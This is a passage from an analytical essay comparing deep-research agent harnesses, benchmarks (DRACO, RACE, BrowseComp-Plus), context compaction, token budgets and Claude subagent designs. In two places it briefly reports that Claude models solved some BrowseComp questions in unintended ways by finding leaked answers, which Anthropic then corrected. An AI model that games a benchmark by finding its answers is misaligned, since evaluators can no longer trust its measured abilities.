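Going from three sessions to ten doubled the cost, added 80% more sources and raised the score by 1.9 points. The reports also grew 37% longer, so this small gain could be partly due to their length. Readability peaked at five sessions, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the later decline to the denser, more technical style the writer used when it had more notes.

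The model still mattered inside the same harness. With ten sessions, the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 46.63, which is 6.4 points below GPT-5.

### Revising the outline during the search

FS-Researcher settles its outline after the research. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaffoldAgent*, instead treat the outline as something to improve while the search is going on. Their harness stores it as a tree in which each section has its own evidence attached, and on each step it changes one part of the tree in one of three ways:

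- Expansion splits a section that is too broad into subsections and searches for evidence on each.
- Contraction merges sections that overlap. It needs no new search.
- Revision keeps the structure but searches again for a section with weak evidence and rewords its purpose.

After each change, the harness writes a trial draft of the affected part and computes a utility score. The score is the average of three numbers, which measure whether the new evidence is relevant and not already known, whether the outline is coherent, and whether the draft's claims follow from the evidence. To choose the next section *v*, it takes the one with the highest value of

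−ū(*v*) + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*ᵥ)

Here ū(*v*) is the average utility of past changes to that section, *n*ᵥ is the number of times the harness has visited it, *N* is the total number of visits, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours sections where earlier changes had low utility, and the second favours sections the harness has visited less often. The process stops when the utility levels off or after 20 steps.

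With Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, citation accuracy rose from 23.78% in a simple search loop to 54.32% in ScaffoldAgent, and supported citations per report rose from 4.7 to 30.4. A longer report doesn't by itself make a larger share of its citations correct, so the accuracy gain is hard to attribute to formatting. The trial drafts seem to explain much of it. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy fell from 62.20% to 50.82% when Yang and colleagues removed the draft score from the utility.

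The RACE score rose much less, from 42.21 to 44.70. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Yang and colleagues made the draft score depend almost entirely on whether the evidence supported the claims, citation accuracy reached 62.92% and RACE dropped to 41.31.

Other methods can also produce accurate citations, and sometimes work better than revising the outline. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an older harness called WebWeaver reached 88.35% citation accuracy, compared with 62.20% for ScaffoldAgent. Changing only the search engine, to Bing, raised ScaffoldAgent's accuracy with Qwen3-32B from 54.32% to 63.37%.

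### Separate planners and section writers

LongCat-DeepResearch, from the Chinese company Meituan, puts much more work into the plan. Three planners each do a short search and propose a plan (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026). Another model instance merges the three plans, a critic looks for missing questions, and a reviser adds them. The finished plan lists what every section has to cover, and it doesn't change after that.

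Separate researchers then work on the sections at the same time. Each sees the whole plan but has its own context window, and writes its section directly from what it has read instead of from a summary. At the end, one editor reads the assembled draft and decides which section should keep repeated material, and other editors make the changes. In a report on portfolio management, two sections described the same 1992 finding about stock returns, so the editor kept the full account in one and left a short mention in the other.

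The extra planning helped up to a point:

| Planning | Share of the rubric the plan covers | Score of the final report |
|---|---|---|
| One planner | 53.8% | 81.67 |
| Three plans merged | 60.5% | 85.13 |
| Merged plan after one round of criticism | 63.1% | 84.34 |
| Merged plan after two rounds | 62.5% | 84.89 |

The scores are from part of ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with criteria written by experts. Merging three independent plans raised the report's score by 3.5 points. Criticising the merged plan made the written plan more complete but didn't improve the reports, possibly because the researchers can go beyond their assignments and would have found the missing points anyway. Each report was graded once, so differences of less than a point are too small to interpret.

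In separate ablations, replacing the three planners and the critic with a single planner and a reviser lowered scores by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks. Using one researcher for the whole report lowered scores by 3.0 points on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other. Removing the editors lowered scores by about a point or less.

### Better research or a better-looking report

It's hard to tell how much of the 17.8-point gap between plain Gemini and Google's product comes from the harness, because Zhu and colleagues don't give the plain model's prompt or the length of its answers. If the model replied with a few paragraphs, as a chatbot would, much of the gap could come from the form of the answer.

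Other results suggest that its score was unusually low. When Du and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's built-in search in 2025, it scored 35.12 and Google's product scored 48.88, a gap of 13.8 points. In the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search scored 40.67, slightly above xAI's research product at 40.24. Du and colleagues suggest that Claude did well because it could search several times.

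The result that casts the most doubt on RACE comes from Yang and colleagues' baselines, in which models wrote the reports from memory, without search. Qwen3-32B scored 39.54, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 43.68 from memory and 43.26 when it could search in a simple loop. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge, while Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference probably matters little, since GPT-5.5 scored the benchmark's four original products only about a point higher than Gemini had.

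If Qwen3-32B scores 39.54 without reading anything, then about seven of the 17.8 points probably don't come from finding information. This is a rough estimate from different models, but the true figure is unlikely to be close to zero. It also supports the objection in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) that a grade for the final report alone doesn't adequately reflect how well a system searches.

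Some of the gap does come from research. In Du and colleagues' test, reports from plain Gemini averaged 33 supported citations and those from Google's product averaged 111, while citation accuracy was about 81% for both. A longer report has room for more citations, but the product still had to find pages that supported them.

Running on Gemini, FS-Researcher beat Google's product on RACE, with its largest lead in insight, even though it had only 57 supported citations per report to Google's 165 in that comparison. Its lead in insight probably comes from how it writes rather than from finding more.

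BrowseComp gives better evidence that FS-Researcher can also improve the search, because its answers are too short for better formatting to raise the score. On 100 BrowseComp questions, GPT-5 got 68.0% right in FS-Researcher, against a reported 54.9% in OpenAI's harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 55.0%, against 43.9% in Anthropic's. The two lower figures probably come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests on the full set of 1,266 questions, because Zhu and colleagues average three runs, and three runs on 100 questions can't average 43.9% or 54.9%. The sample of 100 could easily be a few points easier than the full set, but gains of 11 and 13 points are still larger than I'd expect from chance alone.

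Evidence that controls for length is limited. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark with its own judge and criteria, reports little association between length and score across 800 reports, both overall and within most tasks. That result doesn't carry over to RACE, which uses other criteria. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) paired reports on the same question whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. People with or working towards PhDs checked the pairs. Large judge models picked the better report in 75% to 92% of the 160 pairs, so they respond to something other than length. But the labels originally came from RACE and a similar rubric method, and nobody used the pairs to compare a plain model with a harness.

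Human grades don't settle the question either. Du and colleagues had three experts score each report on 50 Chinese tasks. RACE agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better 71% of the time, compared with 68% among the experts themselves. However, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) lists four finished products as the source of all 200 reports, so the experts never saw a plain model's report. The experts may also like long reports.

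The LongCat team observed the format effect directly in a report on hydroforming, a way of shaping metal. After their editors reworked the report, the judge credited additional facts, most of which were already in the unedited draft. A long report can still score poorly, though. Another LongCat report, at 121,366 characters, scored 11.43 out of 100 because it left out studies that the rubric required.

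The evidence suggests that Google's harness made Gemini 2.5 Pro both a better researcher and a better report writer, and that RACE scores depend more on the writing. On DRACO, where most criteria are specific facts, presentation explained little of the product's lead. Giving plain Gemini's search results to FS-Researcher's Report Writer and grading the reports would be an inexpensive way to help separate the effects of research and writing.

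### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the three-way test on a current model. Yang and colleagues tested ScaffoldAgent with newer models, including GPT-5.4, but compared it only with another multi-agent harness, which it beat by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

The LongCat team's test of LongCat-2.0, a 2026 model, comes closest to repeating this comparison. They ran the model in a simple loop and in their full harness, with the same search and page-reading services. The simple loop scored lower, and a tight length limit can't explain why, because it allowed final reports of up to 65,536 tokens.

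| Set-up | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0, simple loop | 47.65 | 33.13 | 60.33 |
| LongCat-2.0, full harness | 53.58 | 48.68 | 71.90 |
| Newer LongCat model, full harness | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |

On DeepResearch Bench, the harness added 5.9 points, about a third of what Google's harness added to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The simple loop already scored 47.65, close to the reference reports' score. The smaller gain fits the pattern on DRACO, where the harness's lead shrank as the model improved, but a better-equipped baseline would also reduce the gain.

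The harness added far more, 15.6 points, on DeepResearch Bench II, where a report passes a criterion only if it contains a particular fact or inference from an expert's article. RACE may therefore understate how much a harness improves a report's content, even though it rewards format. The LongCat team don't publish the lengths of both sets of reports, so length may account for some of that gain. They also used the harness's runs as training data for their models, so the newer model's further gains may come partly from training on this workflow.

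## BrowseComp-Plus: search engine, context handling and token budget measured separately

On DRACO and DeepResearch Bench, the search engine, context handling and amount of reading all changed along with the harness. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of OpenAI's short-answer benchmark BrowseComp, lets researchers change one of these at a time.

This kind of experiment is very hard to run on the live web. Commercial search engines change their indexes and rankings without notice and publish neither, so two runs a month apart may search different collections. Answers also leak onto the web. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's best single-agent score on BrowseComp from 83.97% to 83.73% because a better check had found three more questions that the model solved in an unintended way.

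### A fixed collection of documents

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* from BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer, and asked it to find web pages that support every clue. Student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking those pages and looking for missing ones. They could document the full chain of clues for 830 questions. Some of the others were probably harder than average, since even someone who knew the answer had trouble finding the evidence.

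Chen and colleagues made the right pages harder to find by adding plausible wrong ones to the collection. They had a model split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran those through Google, and added the results. The collection has 100,195 documents, with about six evidence documents and 76 distractors per question.

Every model gets the same prompt and the same search tool. A search returns five results, and the model sees the first 512 tokens of each. The researchers can then replace the retriever behind the tool without changing anything else.

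### Swapping the retriever

Chen and colleagues compared several retrievers, including BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 is a decades-old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words.

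| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches, BM25 | Searches, Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 23.23 | 21.74 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 25.93 | 23.97 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 11.22 | 10.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 10.35 | 8.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% | 28.67% | 7.44 | 6.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 0.92 | 0.94 |

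The better retriever raised every model's accuracy, usually with one or two fewer searches per question. It also improved the citations. For Opus 4, the share that pointed to a labelled evidence document rose from 35.1% to 58.9%.

But good search didn't make up for a weaker model. Opus 4 with the better retriever was still 20 points behind GPT-5 with the worse one. GPT-5 also searched about twice as often.

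Chen and colleagues then removed the search step and gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question. It answered 93.49% correctly. Qwen3-32B, which never got above about 10% by searching, got 83.25%. Almost all of the difficulty on this benchmark is therefore in finding the documents. That depends on the model as well as the retriever, because the model writes the queries and decides when to stop searching.

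Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which models could open whole documents instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, although it opened fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B rarely used the tool and gained 1.3 points. The test is directly relevant to DRACO, where plain Claude had no listed tool for opening a page.

### How far the retriever result carries

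The gap between retrievers may be smaller outside this collection. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the test after adding millions of ordinary web pages, which made the collection nearly a hundred times larger. The ranking of the retrievers held, as they conclude, but Qwen3-32B's gain from the better retriever shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They ran this check only on two weak models, so it's unclear what would happen with GPT-5. A follow-up benchmark described in *CORE* (2026) could help, because it moves a subset of the questions to an independently built web collection of 553 million documents.

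BM25 also did better in later work. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports 83.1% for GPT-5.5 with BM25 after tuning the retriever's settings and letting it return more results. That is 13 points above GPT-5 with the neural retriever, and the run found about 95% of the evidence documents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% with BM25. A strong model can apparently compensate for a crude retriever by rewording its queries, as long as the retriever returns enough results.

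In code search, the choice of tool seems to matter even less. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested one coding agent with four search tools, and the rate at which it edited exactly the right files varied by at most about 0.04. Across set-ups with three models, the rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. However, word matching is easier in code because programmers usually write a function's name the same way everywhere.

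Better retrievers still raise the top score. LightOn (2026), which makes retrievers, reported 87.59% on BrowseComp-Plus with a small retriever, 7.59 points above the previous best. That score depends on both the model and the retriever. *AgentIR* (2026) makes their effects even harder to separate, because its retriever reads the model's reasoning as well as its query.

Even with a fixed collection, the software that serves the model and the way answers are graded can change the score. *AgentIR* reran one of the original baselines on a newer version of the serving software and got a higher accuracy. Anthropic regraded GPT-5's original answers with its own grading prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and the score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, or 23 more correct answers out of 830. Anthropic attributes the increase to the new prompt, which it says marks fewer correct answers as wrong, but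 the judge model also changed. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* is also switching its judge, from GPT-4.1 to an open model that will stay available.

### Search providers compared under one model

One of the tests missing from DRACO was to connect Perplexity's search engine to plain Claude. By August 2026, OpenRouter offered Perplexity's search to developers next to several rivals, and it ran something close to that test on a different benchmark. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard holds the model fixed and varies the search provider and the number of turns the model may take. An answer counts only if it lists every expected item and nothing else. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

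| Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question at 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% | $3.32 |
| Perplexity | 38.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% | $1.69 |
| Exa | 33.3% | 55.8% | 70.5% | $1.80 |

With 25 turns, the best and worst search providers were 6.5 points apart. Going from one turn to 25 added at least 37 points with each provider. A benchmark that capped the plain model at a few searches would therefore lower its score far more than one that used a weaker search provider.

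Parallel and Perplexity scored too close together to rank, particularly since OpenRouter ran 745 questions with one and 447 with the other. Exa probably does perform worse. Perplexity clearly beat Parallel when the model had only five turns, so a good search engine may matter more when the model can't search for long.

The comparison doesn't include Anthropic's own search, so it can't show whether Perplexity's engine would have improved the DRACO baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.0% with OpenAI's native search and 73.6% with Perplexity's, although the first figure comes from only 100 questions. This is weak evidence against the idea that Perplexity's lead on DRACO came from its search engine alone, because OpenRouter's models read only excerpts from the search results, while many of DRACO's finance tasks depend on figures deep inside long documents.

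### Keeping a long search inside the context window

A search that returns five results of 512 tokens adds about 2,500 tokens to the model's context, so a 200,000-token window fills up after about 80 searches. Whole documents average 5,179 words in BrowseComp-Plus, so opening about 30 of them also fills the window. A harness can deal with this in several ways.

The simplest method is clearing, which deletes old tool results. In its tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic kept only the three latest results from each tool. The model can still see what it wrote about a deleted page, but if it wrote nothing, it has to search again. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites earlier work in which clearing did about as well as summarising. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) found that clearing helps only under some conditions.

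A memory tool lets the model read and write files outside the context window. In the battery-bus example, the model could save the cost of the chargers and the address of the council audit to a file before the harness deletes the audit's text, then open the file again when it writes the report.

The model can also start over with Anthropic's new-context tool, which ends the current context and opens a new one containing only the original task. The memory files are kept. In the Opus 4.5 tests, each context could hold 200,000 tokens, and the total across restarts could reach a million.

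Anthropic measured some of this on BrowseComp-Plus, with the Qwen3 retriever and no tool for opening documents:

| Model | Clearing old results | Clearing plus memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.59% | 72.89% | 5.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.36% | 67.23% | 6.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.53% | 54.70% | 2.17 |

Haiku, the smallest model, gained the least, and its gain is small enough to be chance in a single run. A memory file helps only if the model saves the right things and looks at them later, so a weaker model would plausibly benefit less. The larger gains may not come from the files alone, because Anthropic describes the 72.89% as Opus 4.5's score with all its context options switched on. Anthropic also gives no score without clearing, so the table can't show what clearing added.

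Most harnesses now also compact the context automatically. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that seven do so when the context reaches a threshold. Claude Code compacts when about 13,000 tokens are left in the context window, while an agent called Hermes does so when the window is about half full.

Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, warns that the standard summary may record Claude's findings but omit the question. Claude then often asks the user to repeat it, and the answer scores zero. Li fixes this with one instruction telling the summariser to copy the question word for word.

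The last method keeps irrelevant text from entering the context. Normally the harness adds whole search results and web pages to the context. With what Anthropic calls dynamic filtering, Claude writes a short program that runs the search and returns only the relevant parts. For a question about two companies' share prices, the program might return four numbers instead of several web pages.

Filtering had the largest measured effect of any of these methods. In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), it raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp from 45.3% to 61.6% and Sonnet 4.6's from 33.3% to 46.6%. Both models gained about seven points on DeepSearchQA, and they used 24% fewer input tokens on average across the two benchmarks. Opus 4.6 still cost more to run, presumably because it had to write the filtering programs and output tokens cost more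 than input tokens.

### How much compaction adds with a large window

Compaction doesn't seem to make a strong model much more accurate if the context window is large enough. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2 with compaction at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 with a million-token window and no context management. The difference is about ten questions out of 1,266, which could easily be chance. Compaction also made almost no difference to Opus 4.8 on DRACO.

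Frequent compaction doesn't seem to do much harm. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) compacted so often that the context usually stayed below about 50,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy across a range of coding, search and document tasks. The main benefit is lower cost. For the open models they measured, generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token one.

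Context handling matters more when the window is small for the task. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of compacting on 90 questions about US government finances. In the first, the harness compacted at 80% of the window. In the second, the model chose when to compact and which parts to replace, and could reopen the originals later. With a 32,000-token window, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% with the first method and 56% with the second. The gain was smaller with larger windows.

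Claude Opus 5.5 didn't benefit. It edited its context in only 4% of tasks, against 42% to 53% for the other three models, and when warned that space was running out, it mostly stopped and gave an answer. It did worse than with automatic compaction until the window was large enough that the two methods scored about the same. So the same harness feature nearly tripled one leading model's score and slightly lowered another's. Devoto and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Sol to edit its own context, since OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an experimental mode with similar tools, but they don't know how any of the models were trained.

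Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the opposite problem. They compacted far too early when the prompt didn't tell them to wait until the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, they scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction at window sizes of 128,000 tokens or more. Adding the instruction, which took one line, prevented most of the early compacting.

### Token budget and effort

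With compaction, a run can use far more tokens than fit in a single context window, so the limit on total tokens becomes a separate setting. Anthropic varied this limit for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. The harness compacted the context at 50,000 tokens, and Claude was given the number of tokens it could use before it had to answer.

Accuracy kept rising as the token limit increased from 1 million to 10 million. Most questions used far fewer tokens than the limit, so the gain came from the hardest ones. Opus 4.5 also improved with a larger limit, but Sonnet 4.5 didn't. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 was about 20 points more accurate than Opus 4.5.

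The results for Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models show that a bigger token budget helps only a model that can keep searching productively, and that a better model can raise scores as much as a great deal of extra reading. Similarly, the two versions of plain Opus read nearly the same amount on DRACO, but the newer one scored 13 points higher. Anthropic had earlier found that token use explained most of the variation in its agents' BrowseComp scores, but these results limit how much of a harness's advantage can be put down to using more tokens.

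Effort settings work partly by making the model search more. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at three levels, here with the better retriever:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Searches, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.37% | 29.88% | 34.58% | 1.87 to 23.87 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 24.94% | 37.59% | 42.89% | 2.21 to 18.35 |

The small model at high effort beat the large one at low effort by almost 10 points. For the large model, raising effort from low to high added 18 points, while replacing BM25 at high effort added 14. Comparisons that don't report the effort setting, such as DRACO's, therefore omit a factor that can affect scores more than the search engine does.

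Opus 4.6 scored higher on BrowseComp without extended thinking, so Anthropic turned it off for that benchmark but left the effort setting at its maximum.

### Harness functions that became settings

Not long ago, a developer who wanted any of these functions had to build them. Now model makers sell many of them as options in the same interface that gives access to the model. Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp show how much that can change a "plain" model:

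| Opus 4.6 with | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| Web search tools, no filtering | 45.3% |
| The same tools with filtering | 61.6% |
| Search, page fetching, filtering by code, compaction, up to 10 million tokens, maximum effort | 83.7% |

The same model gained 38 points without third-party research software. The last step changed several settings at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. A benchmark table could label any of the three rows "Claude Opus 4.6 with web search".

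Li says that outside testers often get lower scores than Anthropic because of how they configure the harness. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that explanation, but a 38-point range makes it believable. Li's configuration sets effort to the maximum, gives Claude a budget of 3 million tokens, compacts at 200,000 and allows 10,000 searches. It also allows up to 64,000 output tokens per call, while the sample request in Anthropic's announcement of its filtering tools allows 4,096. Running too many questions at once can also lower the score, because the search tool starts rejecting requests. The interface doesn't report an error, so a disappointing score may be the only sign of the problem.

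In Li's set-up, Anthropic's servers run the searches, the filtering programs and the compaction. The developer's code does little more than send the conversation back each time Claude pauses, until Claude finishes.

In February 2026, Anthropic made filtering the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in its new search tools, so developers who switched to those tools added a function to their harness without asking for it. Anthropic also made the memory tool generally available at the same time.

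Model makers also use these functions when they report their own scores. For BrowseComp, Moonshot AI copied the compaction method from Anthropic's documentation. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page lists makers' published results as model scores. The two highest in November 2026 were 92.1 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.9 for Meituan's LongCat-2.5. Moonshot compacted context at 200,000 tokens and allowed 500 steps. Meituan discarded old context at 256,000 tokens, added a step that verifies answers, and allowed 1,024 rounds.

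A comparison between a product and a plain model therefore needs to state its date and settings. DRACO's plain Claude was probably much closer to the top row of the Opus 4.6 table than to the bottom one. To outperform the bottom-row configuration, a product would need features that the interface doesn't yet supply, such as its own search index, or planning and writing procedures like those of FS-Researcher and LongCat.

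## Claude with subagents: dividing a search among several instances

Compaction, clearing and memory files help one model instance get through a long search. A harness can also split the search among several instances, each with its own context window. An instance called the orchestrator divides the work among the others, called subagents, and combines their results. Claude's Research tool works this way. Anthropic has published scores for Claude with and without subagents since 2025.

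### How the Research tool divides a question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes the design. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the harness cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then creates subagents and gives each one a part of the question. Each subagent runs its own searches, assesses the results and sends back condensed findings. The orchestrator reads them and either creates more subagents or ends the research. Finally, a citation agent reads the report and the source documents to find the passage that supports each claim.

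For the battery-bus question, the orchestrator might assign one subagent to each town. A subagent could read a hundred pages about its town and return half a page with the price of the buses, the running costs and a link to the council audit. The orchestrator's context would fill slowly because it receives only the half page, but it would also miss anything the subagent left out. If the subagent didn't mention that a national grant paid for the buses, the orchestrator would have no reason to tell the other subagents to look for grants.

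The assignments therefore have to be precise. According to the later part of the post, quoted in Willison (2025), each subagent needs an objective, a format for its findings, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. In early versions of the system, agents created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with updates. Anthropic fixed such problems mainly by rewriting the prompts. The orchestrator then usually started three to five subagents at once, and each could use several tools at the same time. These two changes cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

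### A 90% gain on an internal test

Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. Sonnet 4 is smaller and cheaper than Opus 4, so the gain didn't come from giving the searches to a better model.

The 90.2% is a relative gain, and it's hard to interpret without the two scores. If the test is out of 100, Opus 4 alone can't have scored above 52.6, because a 90.2% gain on a higher score would take it past 100. A rise from 20 to 38 and a rise from 50 to 95 are both gains of about 90%, but the first removes less than a quarter of the errors and the second removes nine-tenths.

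Anthropic gives the example of finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent ran its searches one after another and failed to find the answer, while the multi-agent system split the job among subagents and succeeded. This question is almost ideal for subagents because each company's directors can be looked up separately. Anthropic says its system does especially well on questions that involve several independent lines of search, so the gain on other questions is probably smaller.

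The multi-agent system also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. If the test resembled typical use, Opus 4 with subagents used nearly four times as many tokens as Opus 4 alone. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit of multi-agent systems to the extra tokens they use.

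### What the token analysis can show

Anthropic bases that view on an analysis of BrowseComp scores. The number of tokens used, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and token use alone explained 80%. The 80% figure describes variation in scores on this benchmark, so it doesn't show that tokens are four-fifths of what makes a research agent good.

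The share of variance that a factor explains depends on how much the researchers varied it. If they test two similar models with budgets ranging from 50,000 to 5 million tokens, token use will explain most of the differences in score. If they test ten very different models with one fixed budget, the choice of model will explain most of the differences. An extra million tokens could still have the same effect on any particular model in both studies.

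Token use can also be a result of searching well. A model that keeps producing promising queries will keep searching, while one that can't will stop and answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 searched about twice as often as Opus 4 and got far more questions right, but forcing Opus 4 to run twice as many searches wouldn't have given it GPT-5's queries. Every search result also adds tokens, so the number of tool calls isn't a separate cause.

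Experiments that change the budget or the model give better evidence. Anthropic found that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget. Its later test of token budgets on BrowseComp showed that extra tokens help some models but not others. To show that subagents also help, a study would have to compare them with a single agent that gets the same extra tokens.

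### Which instance needs the stronger model

In November 2025, Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on an internal multi-agent search test with different combinations of models. The last column gives the share of the single agent's errors that each team removed.

| Orchestrator | Subagents | Score | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, working alone | none | 74.8 | |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku | 87.0 | 48% |
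| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet | 85.4 | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3 | 69% |
| Sonnet | Sonnet | 66.5 | none |

Replacing the Sonnet orchestrator with Opus raised the score by 18.9 points with the same subagents, while replacing Haiku subagents with Opus raised it by only 5.3. The orchestrator seems to need the better model, perhaps because a badly worded assignment wastes the subagent's work. Haiku subagents scored slightly higher than the more capable Sonnet ones, probably by chance.

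A team of Sonnets also scored 8.3 points below a single Opus. Subagents didn't make up for a weaker model here, just as a better search engine didn't on BrowseComp-Plus.

Using Haiku, the cheapest Claude model, for the subagents removed nearly half of the errors, which makes it the most interesting case for anyone concerned with cost. However, adding subagents also adds context windows and tokens, so the 12.2-point gain could come from dividing the work, from doing more of it, or from both.

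### Single agents and teams on BrowseComp

Anthropic has run several models on BrowseComp both with and without subagents, which allows a longer comparison. Steel.dev collects the results for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, alongside results for other companies' models. Mythos 5 is a larger Claude model from June 2026.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
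| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 2.8 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 5.3 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7 | 86.6 | 1.9 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 92.2 | 1.8 | 19% |

These gains are much smaller than the 17.5 points on the internal test. BrowseComp questions have one short answer, whereas a request like the one about board members requires a long list. Opus 4.5's baseline was also lower on the internal test, which left more room for improvement. The difference is less extreme when the gains are measured as a share of errors, at 69% on the internal test and 12% to 44% for Claude models on BrowseComp.

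Every team beat its single agent, so the effect is very likely real, but the individual gains are less certain. Sonnet 5's gain of 1.9 points is about 24 questions out of 1,266, and some of that could be chance. Opus 4.6's gain may be slightly overstated because of how Anthropic corrected for answers that had leaked onto the web. Anthropic marked the single agent's three suspect answers wrong, but it reran the multi-agent system on its eleven suspect questions and marked eight of the new answers correct. Marking all eleven wrong would reduce the gain from 2.8 points to 2.2.

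On DRACO, the harness's lead shrank when the model improved, but on BrowseComp, subagents removed a larger share of errors for newer models: 17% for Opus 4.6, 27% for Opus 4.8 and 33% for Opus 5. Newer models may be better at delegating, which Anthropic described in its 2025 post as a weakness of models at the time. But Anthropic also changed the multi-agent harness over the same period, so the trend can't be attributed to the models alone.

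### Two ways of organising Opus 5

Anthropic tested two designs for Opus 5. In one, an orchestrator can create any number of subagents and keeps working while they run. Each subagent sees only its instructions, not the original question, and can exchange messages with the orchestrator and the other subagents. When a subagent finishes, it stays available for further instructions, so the orchestrator could later send a question about grants to the subagent assigned to the first town.

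The other design is a team of five or ten equals. They all see the full question, have the same search tools, and message each other as they work. One of them coordinates and submits the answer. This team is less likely to miss something because of a poorly worded assignment, but its members could easily duplicate each other's work.

The team of ten got the highest score, 93.6, and the orchestrator with subagents scored 2.8 points above a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. The two designs were therefore about equally accurate. (Anthropic used a pre-release configuration for all of these runs, so the single agent's 90.5 differs slightly from the 90.8 that it reports for Opus 5 elsewhere.)

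Speed improved far more than accuracy. The team of five was 5.6 times as fast as the single agent with the 10-million-token budget, and doubling the team to ten raised this only to 5.9 times. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts, standard processing speeds and the measured running time of the tools, and used the slowest agent's time as the team's. Real waiting times would also depend on how busy the servers were.

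The token limits make this comparison fairer than the one from 2025. Each member of a team could use one million tokens, so a team of ten could use 10 million, the same as the largest limit for a single agent. Even the team of five, with half that limit, did at least as well as the best single agent. But the teams and single agents may not have used the same number of tokens, since most BrowseComp questions take far fewer than the limit. Anthropic reports that cost rose with the number of agents, and says a team can reach a given score faster but at a higher cost. Subagents are therefore a waste of money when one agent can answer the question and speed doesn't matter.

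### Subagents in OpenAI's models

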